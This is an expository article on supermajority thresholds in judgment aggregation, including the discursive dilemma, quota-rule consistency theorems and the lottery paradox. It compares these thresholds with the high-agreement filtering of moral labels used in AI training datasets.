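# Supermajority Thresholds and High-Agreement Filtering of Moral Labels

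## Why moral verdicts are combined by threshold

A supermajority threshold is a share of votes above one half, such as two thirds or 80%, that a claim must reach before a group counts it as accepted. Constitutions often require one for amendments. Two largely separate fields apply such thresholds to moral questions. Judgment aggregation, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies how a group can combine its members' judgments into a single set, uses a high threshold to keep the group from contradicting itself. Builders of moral datasets, which are collections of human moral judgments used to train and test AI systems, often keep only the questions on which most people gave the same answer, a practice called high-agreement filtering. Both uses leave some divided questions without a verdict.

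### From many answers to one label

A moral label is the verdict a dataset records for an item, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". An item can be a short scenario, an action, or a general statement. The people who judge items are called annotators, and they are often paid workers recruited online. The annotators who judge an item are its panel. Suppose a panel of five reads about a man who praises his sister's cooking but secretly dislikes it. Four answer "not wrong" and one answers "wrong". The vote share for "not wrong" is 80%, and the dataset records "not wrong". In most datasets, the label doesn't show that one annotator disagreed.

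In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) scored language models against annotators' majority answers to 500 items from ETHICS, a large collection of everyday moral scenarios. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, and the score excluded items without a usable majority. Although the researchers had picked short, clear items, two annotators gave different final answers in roughly one comparison out of eight. Machidon and colleagues call the majority label a "pragmatic comparison point" and deny that it is moral ground truth.

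That caution is not universal. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and describes a prevailing habit of treating disagreement as noise to be removed by majority vote or statistical inference. The review attacks this habit and might overstate it, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same practice in work on personal dilemmas from an online forum. Earlier researchers typically reduced all the replies to a dilemma to one yes-or-no label, using either the majority opinion or the most upvoted comment.

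Combining several moral verdicts into one provides a target for training a model or an answer key for a benchmark. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, points out that a group can vote by majority on a single yes-or-no question, or on several unconnected ones, with no risk of inconsistency. Inconsistency can arise when the questions are connected, as moral questions often are, since people judge particular acts partly by general principles and partly by what they take the facts to be.

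### Three judges and one lie

Consider three claims about a lie that somebody has told:

- **Rule:** a lie that prevents no serious harm is wrong.
- **Fact:** this lie prevented no serious harm.
- **Verdict:** this lie was wrong.

Anyone who accepts the rule and the fact has to accept the verdict. Suppose three people, called judges in the theory, consider all three claims.

| | Rule | Fact | Verdict |
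|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Judge 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| Judge 3 | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

Judge 1 accepts the rule that lies preventing no serious harm are wrong, believes this lie prevented none, and concludes that it was wrong. Judge 2 accepts the rule but thinks the lie prevented serious harm, and so does not condemn it. Judge 3 agrees that the lie prevented no serious harm but thinks some such lies are acceptable, including this one. None of them has made a logical mistake. Yet by two votes to one on each question, the group holds that lies preventing no serious harm are wrong, that this lie prevented none, and that it was not wrong.

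This happens because a different majority accepts each premise. Judges 1 and 2 accept the rule, and Judges 1 and 3 accept the fact. Only Judge 1 accepts both, so the other two outvote Judge 1 on the conclusion.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires that the defendant had an obligation and broke it. A majority can accept each of these points while a majority also finds no liability. List traces a similar example back to 1921, and treats Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, in which majority preferences run in a circle, as an instance of the same general problem. The philosopher Philip Pettit and others later saw that the dilemma can arise outside courts and legal doctrine, wherever a group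 decides connected questions by majority.

List and Pettit (2002) gave the first formal treatment in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. They call it a dilemma because the group wants to follow its members' votes on every question and to hold a rational set of views, but cannot always do both. In the case of the lie, the group could base its verdict on its votes on the rule and the fact, and so condemn the lie although two of the three judges did not. Or it could keep the majority's verdict and give up the rule or the fact, even though a majority accepted each.

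This pattern does not depend on the subject being moral. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) produce it with three experts who disagree about greenhouse gas levels in 2050 and about whether such levels would leave the Arctic Ocean free of ice. They add that problems of combining judgments also arise when someone has to merge the inputs of several AI agents.

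### What counts as a rational set of verdicts

The four terms defined below describe exactly what went wrong with the lie. Their definitions follow *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007).

The agenda is the set of propositions, with their negations, that the group has to judge. In the example it has six members: the rule, the fact, the verdict, and the negation of each. In the table, rejecting a claim means accepting its negation. This convention causes no problems for judges who take a side on every proposition, but it matters when the group uses a threshold, because a group can fail to accept a claim without accepting its negation.

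A set of judgments is consistent if everything in it can be true together. It is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation. It is deductively closed if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from the accepted propositions.

Each judge in the table meets all of these standards, but the majority meets only completeness, since it takes a side on each of the three claims. Its judgments cannot all be true. They also lack deductive closure, because the majority accepts the rule and the fact but not the conclusion they imply, that the lie was wrong.

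In the older literature, List and Pettit defined consistency more weakly than it is defined here, as never accepting both a proposition and its negation. The majority judgments in the table meet that definition and fail only deductive closure. If the group also accepted what its judgments imply, it would hold both that the lie was wrong and that it was not.

### Raising the bar to avoid contradiction

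A quota rule applies to each proposition separately. A group of *n* judges accepts a proposition *p* if and only if at least *m* of them accept it, where *m* is a number from 1 to *n* fixed in advance. This number, or the equivalent share of judges, is called the acceptance threshold or quota, and it may differ from one proposition to another. Majority voting is the special case in which *m* is the smallest whole number above half of *n*.

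With three judges, the only threshold above a majority is unanimity. Requiring unanimity removes the contradiction in the table, but it also leaves the group with no view on the rule, the fact or the lie, because the judges don't unanimously accept or reject any of them.

List and Pettit include supermajority thresholds among the ways out of the dilemma and call this the special-support strategy. It achieves consistency by giving up completeness, so the group may leave some questions undecided. They think the strategy is attractive when a group can function despite these gaps, but that in most situations a group that could decide only when its members largely agreed would be stuck in "a state of suspended animation". A large group can at least choose a threshold between a bare majority and unanimity, and how high the threshold must be to ensure consistency depends on how the group's claims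 are logically connected.

The idea of applying such a threshold to questions like the wrongness of abortion comes from *When to Defer to Majority Testimony* (Pettit, 2006). Pettit's question concerns a single person. Should you change your mind about a belief when you learn that most people who are as intelligent, informed and impartial as you are, and who made up their minds independently, disagree with you?

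It is sometimes reasonable to defer to the majority. If you remember a car going through a red light and nearly all the other bystanders saw green, you should probably conclude that you misperceived it. Pettit supports this with Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if judges are independent and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

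Pettit treats abortion differently from the traffic light, even assuming there is a fact about whether abortion is wrong, because a belief about abortion is tied to far more of your other beliefs. He finds each way of deferring to the majority on abortion unsatisfactory. If you change only that belief, it no longer fits with the rest. If you change every belief that a majority disputes, your new beliefs may contradict one another, because the discursive dilemma shows that a majority's views can be inconsistent. If you change the one belief and adjust the others until they fit, your final view depends on which disagreement you happened to meet first.

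Pettit then suggests that one could do better by deferring only to supermajorities, say of 70%. In the example of the lie, suppose 70% of a group accept the rule and 70% accept the fact. At least 40% must then accept both. Being consistent, these people also accept the verdict that the lie was wrong, so at most 60% can reject it. Since 60% is short of the threshold, you are never asked to believe all three of the clashing claims.

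When the paper was reprinted in 2007, Pettit added a paragraph, prompted by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, conceding that a threshold of 60% is too low. If 60% of a group accept each of two claims, as few as 20% may accept both. Up to 80% are then free to reject the verdict, so all three clashing claims can pass. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, showed that a 70% threshold also fails when larger sets of claims are connected.

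Under Pettit's policy, a person who finds no supermajority against a belief keeps it, apart from any adjustments needed to fit changes in their other beliefs. This default does not carry over to datasets, because a dataset has no earlier verdict to keep.

### Raising the bar to remove unclear items

Dataset builders who set a high agreement threshold usually have a goal other than preventing one label from contradicting another. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), who introduced the ETHICS dataset in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, had several workers relabel each example and discarded scenarios with low agreement. Their stated aim was to make every example unambiguous.

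A second aim of thresholds is to remove mistaken labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes having eleven language models label the same material and treating the labels with more votes as more reliable. The reasoning resembles Pettit's about bystanders. If there is a right answer and most judges can usually find it, broad agreement is a sign that they have.

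Ambiguity and error call for different remedies, but a split vote does not show which is present. If three of five annotators say "wrong", the other two may have skimmed the scenario, the text may leave out something important, or all five may have understood it and disagree about morals. A filter on vote shares treats these cases alike. Researchers can also use agreement to select the scenarios that annotators disagree on. *MoralReason* (2025) draws on MoralChoice, an existing set of scenarios divided into low- and high-ambiguity groups by how far annotators agreed. It uses only the high-ambiguity group because it studies how training changes a model's decisions where no answer is obvious beforehand.

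In *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources*, Endriss and Fernández treat crowd labelling of language data as a problem of judgment aggregation. The simplest method they describe gives each item the category that most annotators chose, and can declare no winner if that category misses a quota. They also observe that some items constrain one another. If annotators mark words A and B as synonyms, and B and C as synonyms, then A and C should not be labelled as opposites. Their case study concerns language, but the rule, the fact and the verdict about the lie constrain one another in the same way.

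On a single yes-or-no item, the quota rule and the filter use the same arithmetic. Keeping an item if either "wrong" or "not wrong" reaches 80% is the same as applying an 80% quota to a proposition and to its negation. If neither reaches 80%, judgment aggregation keeps the item on the agenda as an open question, whereas the filter removes it from the dataset.

The two purposes also require different thresholds. Suppose people split 55 to 45 on an item that has no logical connection to any other. The majority verdict cannot contradict anything, so someone worried only about consistency has no reason to withhold it, though someone worried about ambiguity has good reason to discard the item. In the lie example, filtering out ambiguous items by requiring at least two-thirds agreement would not prevent inconsistency. All three claims in the table were settled by two votes to one, so the filter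 would keep them all, and the dataset would affirm the rule, affirm the fact and deny what follows from them.

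## How a high threshold prevents contradictions

The level of agreement a group needs to avoid contradicting itself depends on how many claims it takes to make a contradiction. Dietrich and List worked out the exact relationship in their paper on quota rules.

### The smallest sets of claims that clash

The rule, the fact and the claim that the lie was not wrong cannot all be true, but any two of them can. Logicians call this a minimal inconsistent set, because removing any one member leaves claims that can all be true together. The set "Anna lied", "Anna and Ben both lied" and "Anna did not lie" is also inconsistent, but it is not minimal, because the first and third claims contradict each other even without the second.

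Every inconsistent set of claims contains at least one minimal inconsistent set, which can be found by removing claims until removing any more would make the rest consistent. So a group avoids contradiction as long as it never accepts every claim in a minimal inconsistent set.

Let *z* be the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda. If the claims are logically independent, the only way to produce a contradiction is to accept both a claim and its negation, so *z* is 2. For the agenda about the lie, *z* is 3.

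### The required share

A uniform quota rule uses the same acceptance threshold *m* for every proposition. Dietrich and List prove that with *n* judges such a rule is consistent if and only if

*m* > *n* − *n*/*z*.

The threshold must be more than (*z* − 1)/*z* of the judges. "Consistent" here means that no possible combination of votes leads the group into contradiction, provided that every judge votes on the whole agenda and has a complete and consistent set of views.

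| Largest minimal inconsistent set (*z*) | Required share | Votes needed out of 5 | Out of 10 | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% | 3 | 6 | 51 |
| 3 | more than 66.7% | 4 | 7 | 67 |
| 4 | more than 75% | 4 | 8 | 76 |
| 5 | more than 80% | 5 | 9 | 81 |
| 20 | more than 95% | 5 | 10 | 96 |

Because votes come in whole numbers, the required threshold rises in large steps when the group is small. Five judges need four votes when *z* is 3 or 4, and all five when *z* is 5 or more. In general, a group with no more than *z* judges needs unanimity. Rounding occasionally makes a majority sufficient. A majority of four judges is three, or 75%, so four judges can safely use majority voting when *z* is 3, but groups of three, or of five or more, cannot.

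### Why large supermajorities rule out contradiction

List proves that the threshold is high enough by extending the reasoning behind Pettit's 70%, which is that supermajorities of this size must have a member in common. Suppose at least 67 of 100 judges accept each of the three claims about the lie. Then at least 34 accept both the rule and the fact. At most 33 judges do not accept the third claim, that the lie was not wrong, so at least one of those 34 accepts all three claims, which contradict each other. But every judge is consistent, so the three claims cannot all have reached 67 votes.

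The same argument works for a minimal inconsistent set of any size *z*. If more than (*z* − 1)/*z* of the judges accept each claim in the set, then fewer than 1/*z* fail to accept any given claim. Across all *z* claims, the judges who fail to accept at least one must therefore number fewer than the whole group, so at least one judge accepts every claim. Smaller minimal inconsistent sets need a lower threshold, so a threshold high enough for the largest set also works for the smaller ones.

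The judges in this argument can also be moral theories. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, apply judgment aggregation to competing standards of truth. One of their examples is moral theories that agree that killing innocent people is wrong but disagree about trolley problems, in which someone must choose between harming one person and letting several others come to harm. Suppose a moral claim counts as true overall when a large enough share of the theories supports it. Requiring a share above (*z* − 1)/*z* keeps the overall truths consistent because, as before, a contradiction among them would mean that some theory contradicts itself.

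The proof requires that no judge hold contradictory views, since a judge who did could accept all the clashing claims. It also requires the same judges to vote on every claim, because supermajorities of different panels may have no member in common.

### Why a lower threshold will not do

List also gives an example in which four consistent judges give 75% support to each of four incompatible claims. The table below keeps his pattern of votes but replaces his letters with three lies.

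| | Anna's lie was wrong | Ben's lie was wrong | Carla's lie was wrong | At least one of these lies was not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Judge 2 | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| Judge 3 | accept | accept | reject | accept |
| Judge 4 | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Support | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Judges 1, 2 and 3 each excuse a different one of three lies, and Judge 4 excuses none. Each judge's views are consistent. But a group that accepts whatever 75% of its members accept would condemn all three lies and also hold that at least one of them was not wrong. Pettit's 70% threshold therefore fails to prevent contradictions.

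This pattern extends to a minimal inconsistent set of any size *z*. Suppose the judges are split into *z* equal groups, and each group rejects a different claim and accepts all the others. Because the set is minimal, the claims each group accepts are consistent. Exactly (*z* − 1)/*z* of the judges then accept each claim. The required share therefore has to be *above* (*z* − 1)/*z*, so the wording of a threshold matters. "At least 80%" allows a contradiction among five claims, while "more than 80%" does not.

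The example is a worst case, though, because it needs the disagreement to be spread evenly, with a different quarter of the judges rejecting each claim. If most of the judges who excuse a lie excuse Anna's, the claim that her lie was wrong falls below 75% and the contradiction disappears. A group whose threshold is too low can contradict itself, but it may go a long time without doing so. How often it does depends on how people's disagreements are spread across the claims, which the theorem doesn't cover.

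### Different thresholds for different claims

A group may want more agreement before it endorses a general moral principle than before it judges a single act. Dietrich and List allow each proposition *p* its own threshold *m*ₚ. The rule is then consistent if and only if every minimal inconsistent set *Z* on the agenda meets this condition:

the sum of *m*ₚ over all *p* in *Z* > *n*(|*Z*| − 1),

where |*Z*| is the number of propositions in *Z*.

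This follows from counting votes. A consistent judge accepts at most |*Z*| − 1 of the propositions in *Z*, so *n* judges together cast at most *n*(|*Z*| − 1) votes for them. If the thresholds add up to more than this, the propositions cannot all pass. Otherwise, consistent judges can vote in a way that passes them all. When all the thresholds are equal, the condition reduces to the formula for a uniform rule.

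Suppose 30 judges consider the lie. If the same threshold applies to the rule, the fact and "not wrong", each claim needs at least 21 votes. If the thresholds differ, they must add up to more than 60. The group could require 24 votes for the rule, 21 for the fact and 16 for "not wrong", a total of 61. A bare majority could then declare the lie not wrong, but endorsing the general rule would take 80% support. The group could instead accept both the rule and the fact by bare majorities of 16, but it would then need 29 votes to declare the lie not wrong.

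A claim and its negation also form a minimal inconsistent set, so their thresholds must add up to more than 30. Within these limits, the group can choose where to be strict, but it can be lenient about one claim only by being stricter about another.

### Earlier results on voting cycles

The same formula appeared in voting theory decades before anyone applied it to judgments. Suppose three people rank lying, stealing and breaking a promise from worst to least bad:

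- Person 1: lying, stealing, breaking a promise.
- Person 2: stealing, breaking a promise, lying.
- Person 3: breaking a promise, lying, stealing.

If two of three people think lying is worse than stealing, two think stealing is worse than breaking a promise, and two think breaking a promise is worse than lying, the majority's comparisons form a circle, as in Condorcet's paradox. John Craven (1971) and Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974) showed that a supermajority rule for comparing options two at a time avoids such circles if its threshold is above *n* − *n*/*k*, where *n* is the number of people and *k* is the number of options.

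Dietrich and List derive this as a special case of their theorem. A circle through *k* options consists of *k* comparisons that cannot all be true, though any *k* − 1 of them can, so it is a minimal inconsistent set of size *k*. If there are only *k* options to compare, no minimal inconsistent set is larger. A group ranking 20 acts by how wrong they are would therefore need more than 95% agreement on each comparison it accepts to be sure of avoiding every circle.

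A later theorem, which Nakamura proved in 1979, gives the number of options that a given voting rule can handle. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) explains that if the voters' own preferences contain no circles and the number of options is below a certain limit, there is always an option that no winning coalition (a group large enough to carry a vote) wants to replace with another. The limit, now called the Nakamura number, is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. A rule requiring four votes out of five has a Nakamura number of 5, so it can handle up to four options.

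Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe stated the overlap condition in a form that also covers rules that give some judges' votes more weight. Each proposition has its own winning coalitions, the groups of judges whose support is enough to get it accepted. A rule has the intersection property if, whenever one winning coalition is picked for each proposition in a minimal inconsistent set, those coalitions share at least one judge. Any rule with this property is consistent. A rule that gives one judge a veto over every proposition has the property on any agenda, because that judge belongs to every winning coalition. List notes that Nehring and Puppe's results concern groups that take a side on every question. His work with Dietrich allows for groups that leave questions open, as they often must under a supermajority threshold.

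### How the required share rises

List observes that *z* typically increases as an agenda becomes larger and more complex, so the safe threshold approaches unanimity. Longer chains of reasoning raise *z*, as do combinations of many claims, such as the one about Anna, Ben and Carla. Adding unrelated claims does not. A thousand of them still have a *z* of 2, so a bare majority is safe for them all.

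Suppose the group considers two more claims about the lie: that anyone who tells a wrongful lie owes an apology, and that this liar owes none. Together with the rule and the fact, they form a minimal inconsistent set of four. If four judges each reject a different claim, each claim has 75% support. The two judges who accept both the rule and the fact must think the lie was wrong, while the two who accept both claims about apologies must think it was not. A group with a 75% threshold therefore takes no position on whether the lie was wrong, but it accepts all four claims, which cannot all be true. Each further step in the reasoning adds one to *z*. With ten conditional principles linking the fact to the final conclusion, *z* is 12 and the threshold must be above 91.7% to prevent contradictions.

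*z* cannot exceed the number of yes-or-no questions on the agenda, unless there is only one question, in which case *z* is 2. This is because a minimal inconsistent set of three or more claims never contains both a claim and its negation, since that pair would already be inconsistent. The set therefore has at most one claim from each question. On an agenda of 20 questions, any threshold above 95% prevents contradictions, however the questions are related. This bound is convenient for someone who has not worked out the logical connections, but it soon becomes useless as the agenda grows. For 1,000 questions it requires more than 99.9% agreement, which in a group of up to 1,000 judges means unanimity.

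Working out the connections could justify a lower threshold, but it can be very difficult. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) examines the problem of checking that none of an agenda's minimal inconsistent sets has more than *k* members. It proves that this problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be even harder than the NP-complete problems. In effect, one has to search every inconsistent set of claims for an inconsistent subset with at most *k* members, and even testing a single set for consistency can be hard. This result concerns the worst case, and a short or simply structured agenda may be easy to check. The number of judges adds little difficulty. Dietrich and List point out that, once the minimal inconsistent sets are known, the number of conditions to test does not depend on the size of the group.

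### Do "if" statements create too many conflicts?

Whether two claims conflict can depend on what "if" means. In *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, Dietrich (2010) argues that the usual formal treatment of "if" creates conflicts that ordinary speakers would not recognise.

Classical logic treats the statement "if this lie prevented no serious harm, then it was wrong" as a material conditional, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Anyone who denies the statement must therefore believe that the lie prevented no serious harm and was not wrong. But someone might sensibly deny it while believing that the lie did prevent serious harm, because they think the lie would have been acceptable even if it had not. Classical logic makes this position a contradiction. Dietrich's example is "if the sun stops shining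 then we burn", which classical logic counts as true just because the sun does not stop shining.

Dietrich prefers to read such statements as subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would be the case if the "if" part were true. On this reading, someone who denies the statement about the lie claims that the lie would not, or at least might not, have been wrong in the situation described. The denial leaves open what the lie actually prevented and whether it was wrong.

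On the classical reading, denying the conditional conflicts with "this lie was wrong" and also with "this lie prevented serious harm". The subjunctive reading removes both conflicts but keeps the original one, since nobody can consistently accept the fact and the conditional while holding that the lie was not wrong. The general rule in the running example already behaves like a subjunctive conditional here. It covers all lies that prevent no serious harm, so a person can reject it because of some other lie.

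If a group uses one threshold and may leave questions open, Dietrich's reading does not change the threshold it needs in this example. The reading removes only conflicts between pairs of claims, which any threshold above one half already prevents. The conflict among three claims remains, so the threshold must still be above two thirds.

The non-classical reading does help a group that must take a side on every question, provided its thresholds can differ between claims. Dietrich considers rules under which the group denies any claim that misses its threshold. On the classical reading, only one set of thresholds avoids contradiction. The group must be unanimous to accept the fact, but it needs only one vote to accept the conditional and one to accept the verdict, so a single judge could condemn the lie on the group's behalf. Dietrich and List had found the same thresholds for an agenda about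 weapons and military action, and called the result "a questionable aggregation rule".

On the subjunctive reading, many more combinations of thresholds prevent contradictions. The verdict's threshold only has to be no higher than the sum of the thresholds for the fact and the conditional, minus the number of judges. With 101 judges, the group could require 76 votes for the fact, 76 for the conditional and 51 for the verdict. If 76 judges accept the fact and 76 accept the conditional, at least 51 accept both, and these judges also accept that the lie was wrong.

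Longer arguments limit this freedom. The threshold for a claim cannot be higher than the threshold for the claim it is inferred from, and it must be lower unless the conditional linking them needs unanimity. In one of Dietrich's examples, ten judges consider chains of reasoning with three levels of claims. Every conditional and every claim at the start of a chain needs eight votes. Claims at the next level need six, and those at the last level need only four, so the group can adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject. If the conditionals and all the claims they connect must share one threshold, only unanimity rules out contradictions.

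Many conflicts also don't depend on the meaning of "if". The four claims about Anna, Ben and Carla contain no conditional, and neither do the comparisons that make up a voting cycle. Dietrich's argument makes the problem less severe for one common kind of agenda, but it gives no general reason to think a modest supermajority is safe.

### What a lower threshold still prevents

If full consistency requires near-unanimity, a group might settle for avoiding the more obvious contradictions. List suggests measuring how blatant an inconsistency is by the size of the smallest inconsistent set of accepted claims. Accepting both "this lie was wrong" and "this lie was not wrong" is more blatant than accepting the rule, the fact and "not wrong" together, and a contradiction that takes five claims to produce is less blatant still. List imagines a person whose beliefs are consistent in every combination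 of up to 1,588 but clash in some combination of 1,589, and calling this person blatantly inconsistent would seem harsh.

A set of beliefs is *k*-consistent if it contains no inconsistent set of *k* or fewer claims. List proves that any threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees *k*-consistency, no matter how large the agenda's minimal inconsistent sets are. The proof applies the same overlap argument, but only to sets of *k* or fewer claims.

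A judge with consistent views must reject at least one claim in any inconsistent set. If every accepted claim has at least 80% support, at most 20% of judges reject any given claim, so it takes at least five claims for every judge to have rejected one. Any contradiction among accepted claims must therefore involve at least five of them. The minimum is four claims at a 70% threshold, ten at 90%, and twenty at 95%.

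This weaker guarantee also requires only that each judge be *k*-consistent, which is a considerable advantage because few people have checked all their moral views against one another. With an 80% threshold, a group will avoid contradictions among four or fewer claims, even if some members' own views conflict in larger combinations.

List concedes that the number of claims involved is a crude measure of how blatant a contradiction is. Hardly anyone may notice a conflict between two long, differently worded statements, but a conflict among five short ones about the same lie may be obvious. The number still has a practical meaning. Under an 80% threshold, someone who never relies on more than four of the group's accepted claims in a single argument will not encounter a contradiction among them, while someone who combines five might.

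## What a threshold rule leaves undecided

A group that requires 80% support before it accepts a claim has no view on any claim that divides its members more evenly. Every threshold above a bare majority can leave claims undecided in this way if the same threshold applies to a claim and its negation.

### When a group always reaches a verdict

Write *m*(*p*) for the number of votes a proposition *p* needs. Dietrich and List prove that a quota rule is complete if and only if, for every *p* on the agenda,

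*m*(*p*) + *m*(not-*p*) ≤ *n* + 1.

To see why, suppose *p* gets *m*(*p*) − 1 votes, one short of its threshold. Every judge accepts either *p* or its negation, so the other *n* − *m*(*p*) + 1 votes go to not-*p*. The group reaches a verdict only if those votes are enough for not-*p* to pass. If *p* gets fewer votes, not-*p* gets more, so this is the only case to check.

When both thresholds equal *m*, the condition becomes 2*m* ≤ *n* + 1, which no supermajority can meet. With ten judges and a threshold of eight, the two thresholds add up to 16, above the limit of 11, so the group has no view on any claim that gets three to seven votes. With 100 judges and a threshold of 80, it has no view on claims that get 21 to 79 votes. Even simple majority voting leaves ties undecided when the number of judges is even.

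### Accepting the premises without the conclusion

Contested claims are not the only ones affected. A group can also fail to accept something that follows from claims it has already accepted.

Suppose ten judges vote on two unrelated claims, *p* and *q*, and the group accepts a claim when at least eight judges accept it. Judges 1 to 6 accept both, Judges 7 and 8 accept only *p*, and Judges 9 and 10 accept only *q*. Each claim gets eight votes, so the group accepts each one. But only six judges accept "*p* and *q*", and only four accept its negation, so the group has no view on whether both claims are true.

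The same votes can arise over the rule, the fact and the verdict about the lie:

| | Rule: a lie that prevents no serious harm is wrong | Fact: this lie prevented no serious harm | Verdict: this lie was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1–6 | accept | accept | accept |
| Judges 7–8 | accept | reject | reject |
| Judges 9–10 | reject | accept | reject |
| Votes in favour | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Group | accepts | accepts | no view |

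The group hasn't contradicted itself, because eight votes out of ten is above the two thirds that this agenda requires. But its judgments are not deductively closed, because the two claims it accepts together imply that the lie was wrong, and the group does not accept that conclusion.

A higher threshold makes it rarer for a group to accept a set of premises but not the conclusion they entail, but it doesn't rule this out. In a group of 100 with a threshold of 99, two premises can pass with 99 votes each while their conclusion gets 98 and fails. More generally, if *k* premises each get *m* votes from *n* judges, where *m* is the threshold, as few as *km* − (*k* − 1)*n* judges may accept all of them, and the rest are free to reject the conclusion. The conclusion is sure to pass only if that number is at least *m*, which for two or more premises requires unanimity (*m* = *n*). Dietrich and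 List prove that a uniform quota rule is deductively closed if and only if it requires unanimity or *z*, the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set, is at most 2.

Longer arguments make the shortfall worse. With ten judges and a threshold of eight, a conclusion that follows from two accepted premises has at least six supporters. With three premises the guaranteed number drops to four, and with four premises it drops to two. Eight judges may then reject the conclusion, which is enough for the group to accept its negation. In that case, the four premises and the negated conclusion can't all be true, even though the group accepts each of them. Five is the smallest number of accepted claims that can conflict in this way when the threshold is "at least 80%".

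### The lottery paradox

A version of this problem arises without any voting. Suppose you accept any claim that is at least 90% likely to be true. A fair lottery has ten tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 90% chance of losing, so you accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all ten. If you also accept whatever these claims jointly imply, you must accept that no ticket will win, although you know that one will. Henry Kyburg described this lottery paradox in 1961, using a larger lottery.

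Douven and Romeijn show in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* that the two problems can have the same structure. Judges take the place of the lottery's possible outcomes, and a claim's vote share takes the place of its probability. For example, if ten judges consider ten lies and each excuses a different one, nine of the ten condemn any given lie, yet all ten agree that at least one lie was not wrong.

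Some philosophers respond to the lottery paradox by denying that a person who accepts two claims must also accept their conjunction. You may then believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they will all lose. A group with a supermajority threshold can similarly accept several claims but not what follows from them, even when its threshold is high enough to prevent contradictions. List sees this as a problem for a person who believes exactly what a supermajority believes and suspends judgment on the rest. Only deferring to unanimous opinion generally avoids the problem, but people are rarely unanimous, so that policy would seldom give anyone a new belief.

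### Default verdicts

A group that wants a verdict on every item could set different thresholds for the two sides. It might call an act wrong if at least 80% of judges say so, and "not wrong" otherwise. With ten judges, "wrong" then needs eight votes and "not wrong" needs three. Exactly one verdict passes on every item because the two thresholds add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of judges. To keep it that way, the group must lower one threshold by a vote for each vote it adds to the other.

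Treating an act as not wrong unless eight of the ten judges condemn it gives every act a verdict, but it turns disagreement into permission. An act that seven judges condemn gets the same verdict as one that nobody condemns. The opposite default, under which an act is wrong unless eight judges clear it, would turn the same disagreement into a prohibition. Vote counts cannot settle which default is better, because that depends on the moral question of whether it is worse to condemn an acceptable act or to excuse a wrong one.

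A default can also bring back the contradiction that the high threshold prevented. In the table above, four judges think the lie was not wrong, and three are now enough for the group to accept that claim. The group therefore accepts the rule with eight votes, the fact with eight, and "not wrong" with four, and these three claims cannot all be true. The three thresholds add up to 19, but the condition for unequal thresholds requires a total of more than 20.

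The group could fix this by requiring nine votes for the rule and nine for the fact. But if it also wants a verdict on every claim, it must accept the negation of each on only two votes. Two judges out of ten could commit the group to believing that the lie prevented serious harm. Defaulting to "not wrong" may be defensible as caution about blame, but it is much harder to see why a group should adopt a belief about what happened because a fifth of its members hold it.

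Some agendas require even stranger thresholds. Suppose we replace the general rule with the classical conditional "if this lie prevented no serious harm, then it was wrong". The only thresholds that guarantee complete and consistent judgments then require unanimity to accept that the lie prevented no serious harm, but only one vote to accept the conditional and one to accept that the lie was wrong. Dietrich and List called these thresholds questionable.

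Denying a classical conditional commits the group to both the fact and "not wrong". In a group of *n* members, let *d*, *f* and *w* be the number of votes needed for the denial, the fact and "not wrong". If *d* were less than *f*, the group could contradict itself by denying the conditional while rejecting the fact. So *d* must be at least *f*, and by the same reasoning at least *w*. To stop the group from accepting the fact, the conditional and "not wrong" together, *f* + *w* must be at least *n* + *d*. Since *w* is no larger than *d*, *f* must be at least *n*. The same argument applies to *w*, so all three thresholds equal *n*, and a single vote is enough to accept the opposite of any of the three.

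In effect, the group starts with three default answers: the lie prevented serious harm, the conditional is true, and the lie was wrong. It drops an answer only when every judge rejects it.

No thresholds can both avoid contradictions and always produce a verdict when the third claim uses "if and only if". Suppose that claim is that the lie was wrong if and only if it prevented no serious harm. The group would have to require unanimity both to accept the claim and to deny it, so a divided group would reach no verdict on it. The same problem arises for the view that an act is wrong if and only if it causes harm, once a group has to judge that view together with whether the act is harmful and whether it is wrong.

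### What has to give

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of counting votes, with or without a quota, can give all members equal weight, treat each claim separately and by the same standard, and produce a complete and consistent set of judgments for every combination of consistent individual views. This is true even when the group judges only two independent claims and their conjunction.

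A case with three judges shows why. Judge 1 thinks that Anna's lie and Ben's lie were both wrong. Judge 2 condemns only Anna's, and Judge 3 only Ben's. Exactly two judges accept each of these claims:

- Anna's lie was wrong.
- Ben's lie was wrong.
- The two lies were not both wrong.

A method that depends only on the number of votes, and applies the same standard to every claim, must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires the group to accept their negations, which also contradict one another: Anna's lie was not wrong, Ben's was not wrong, and both were wrong.

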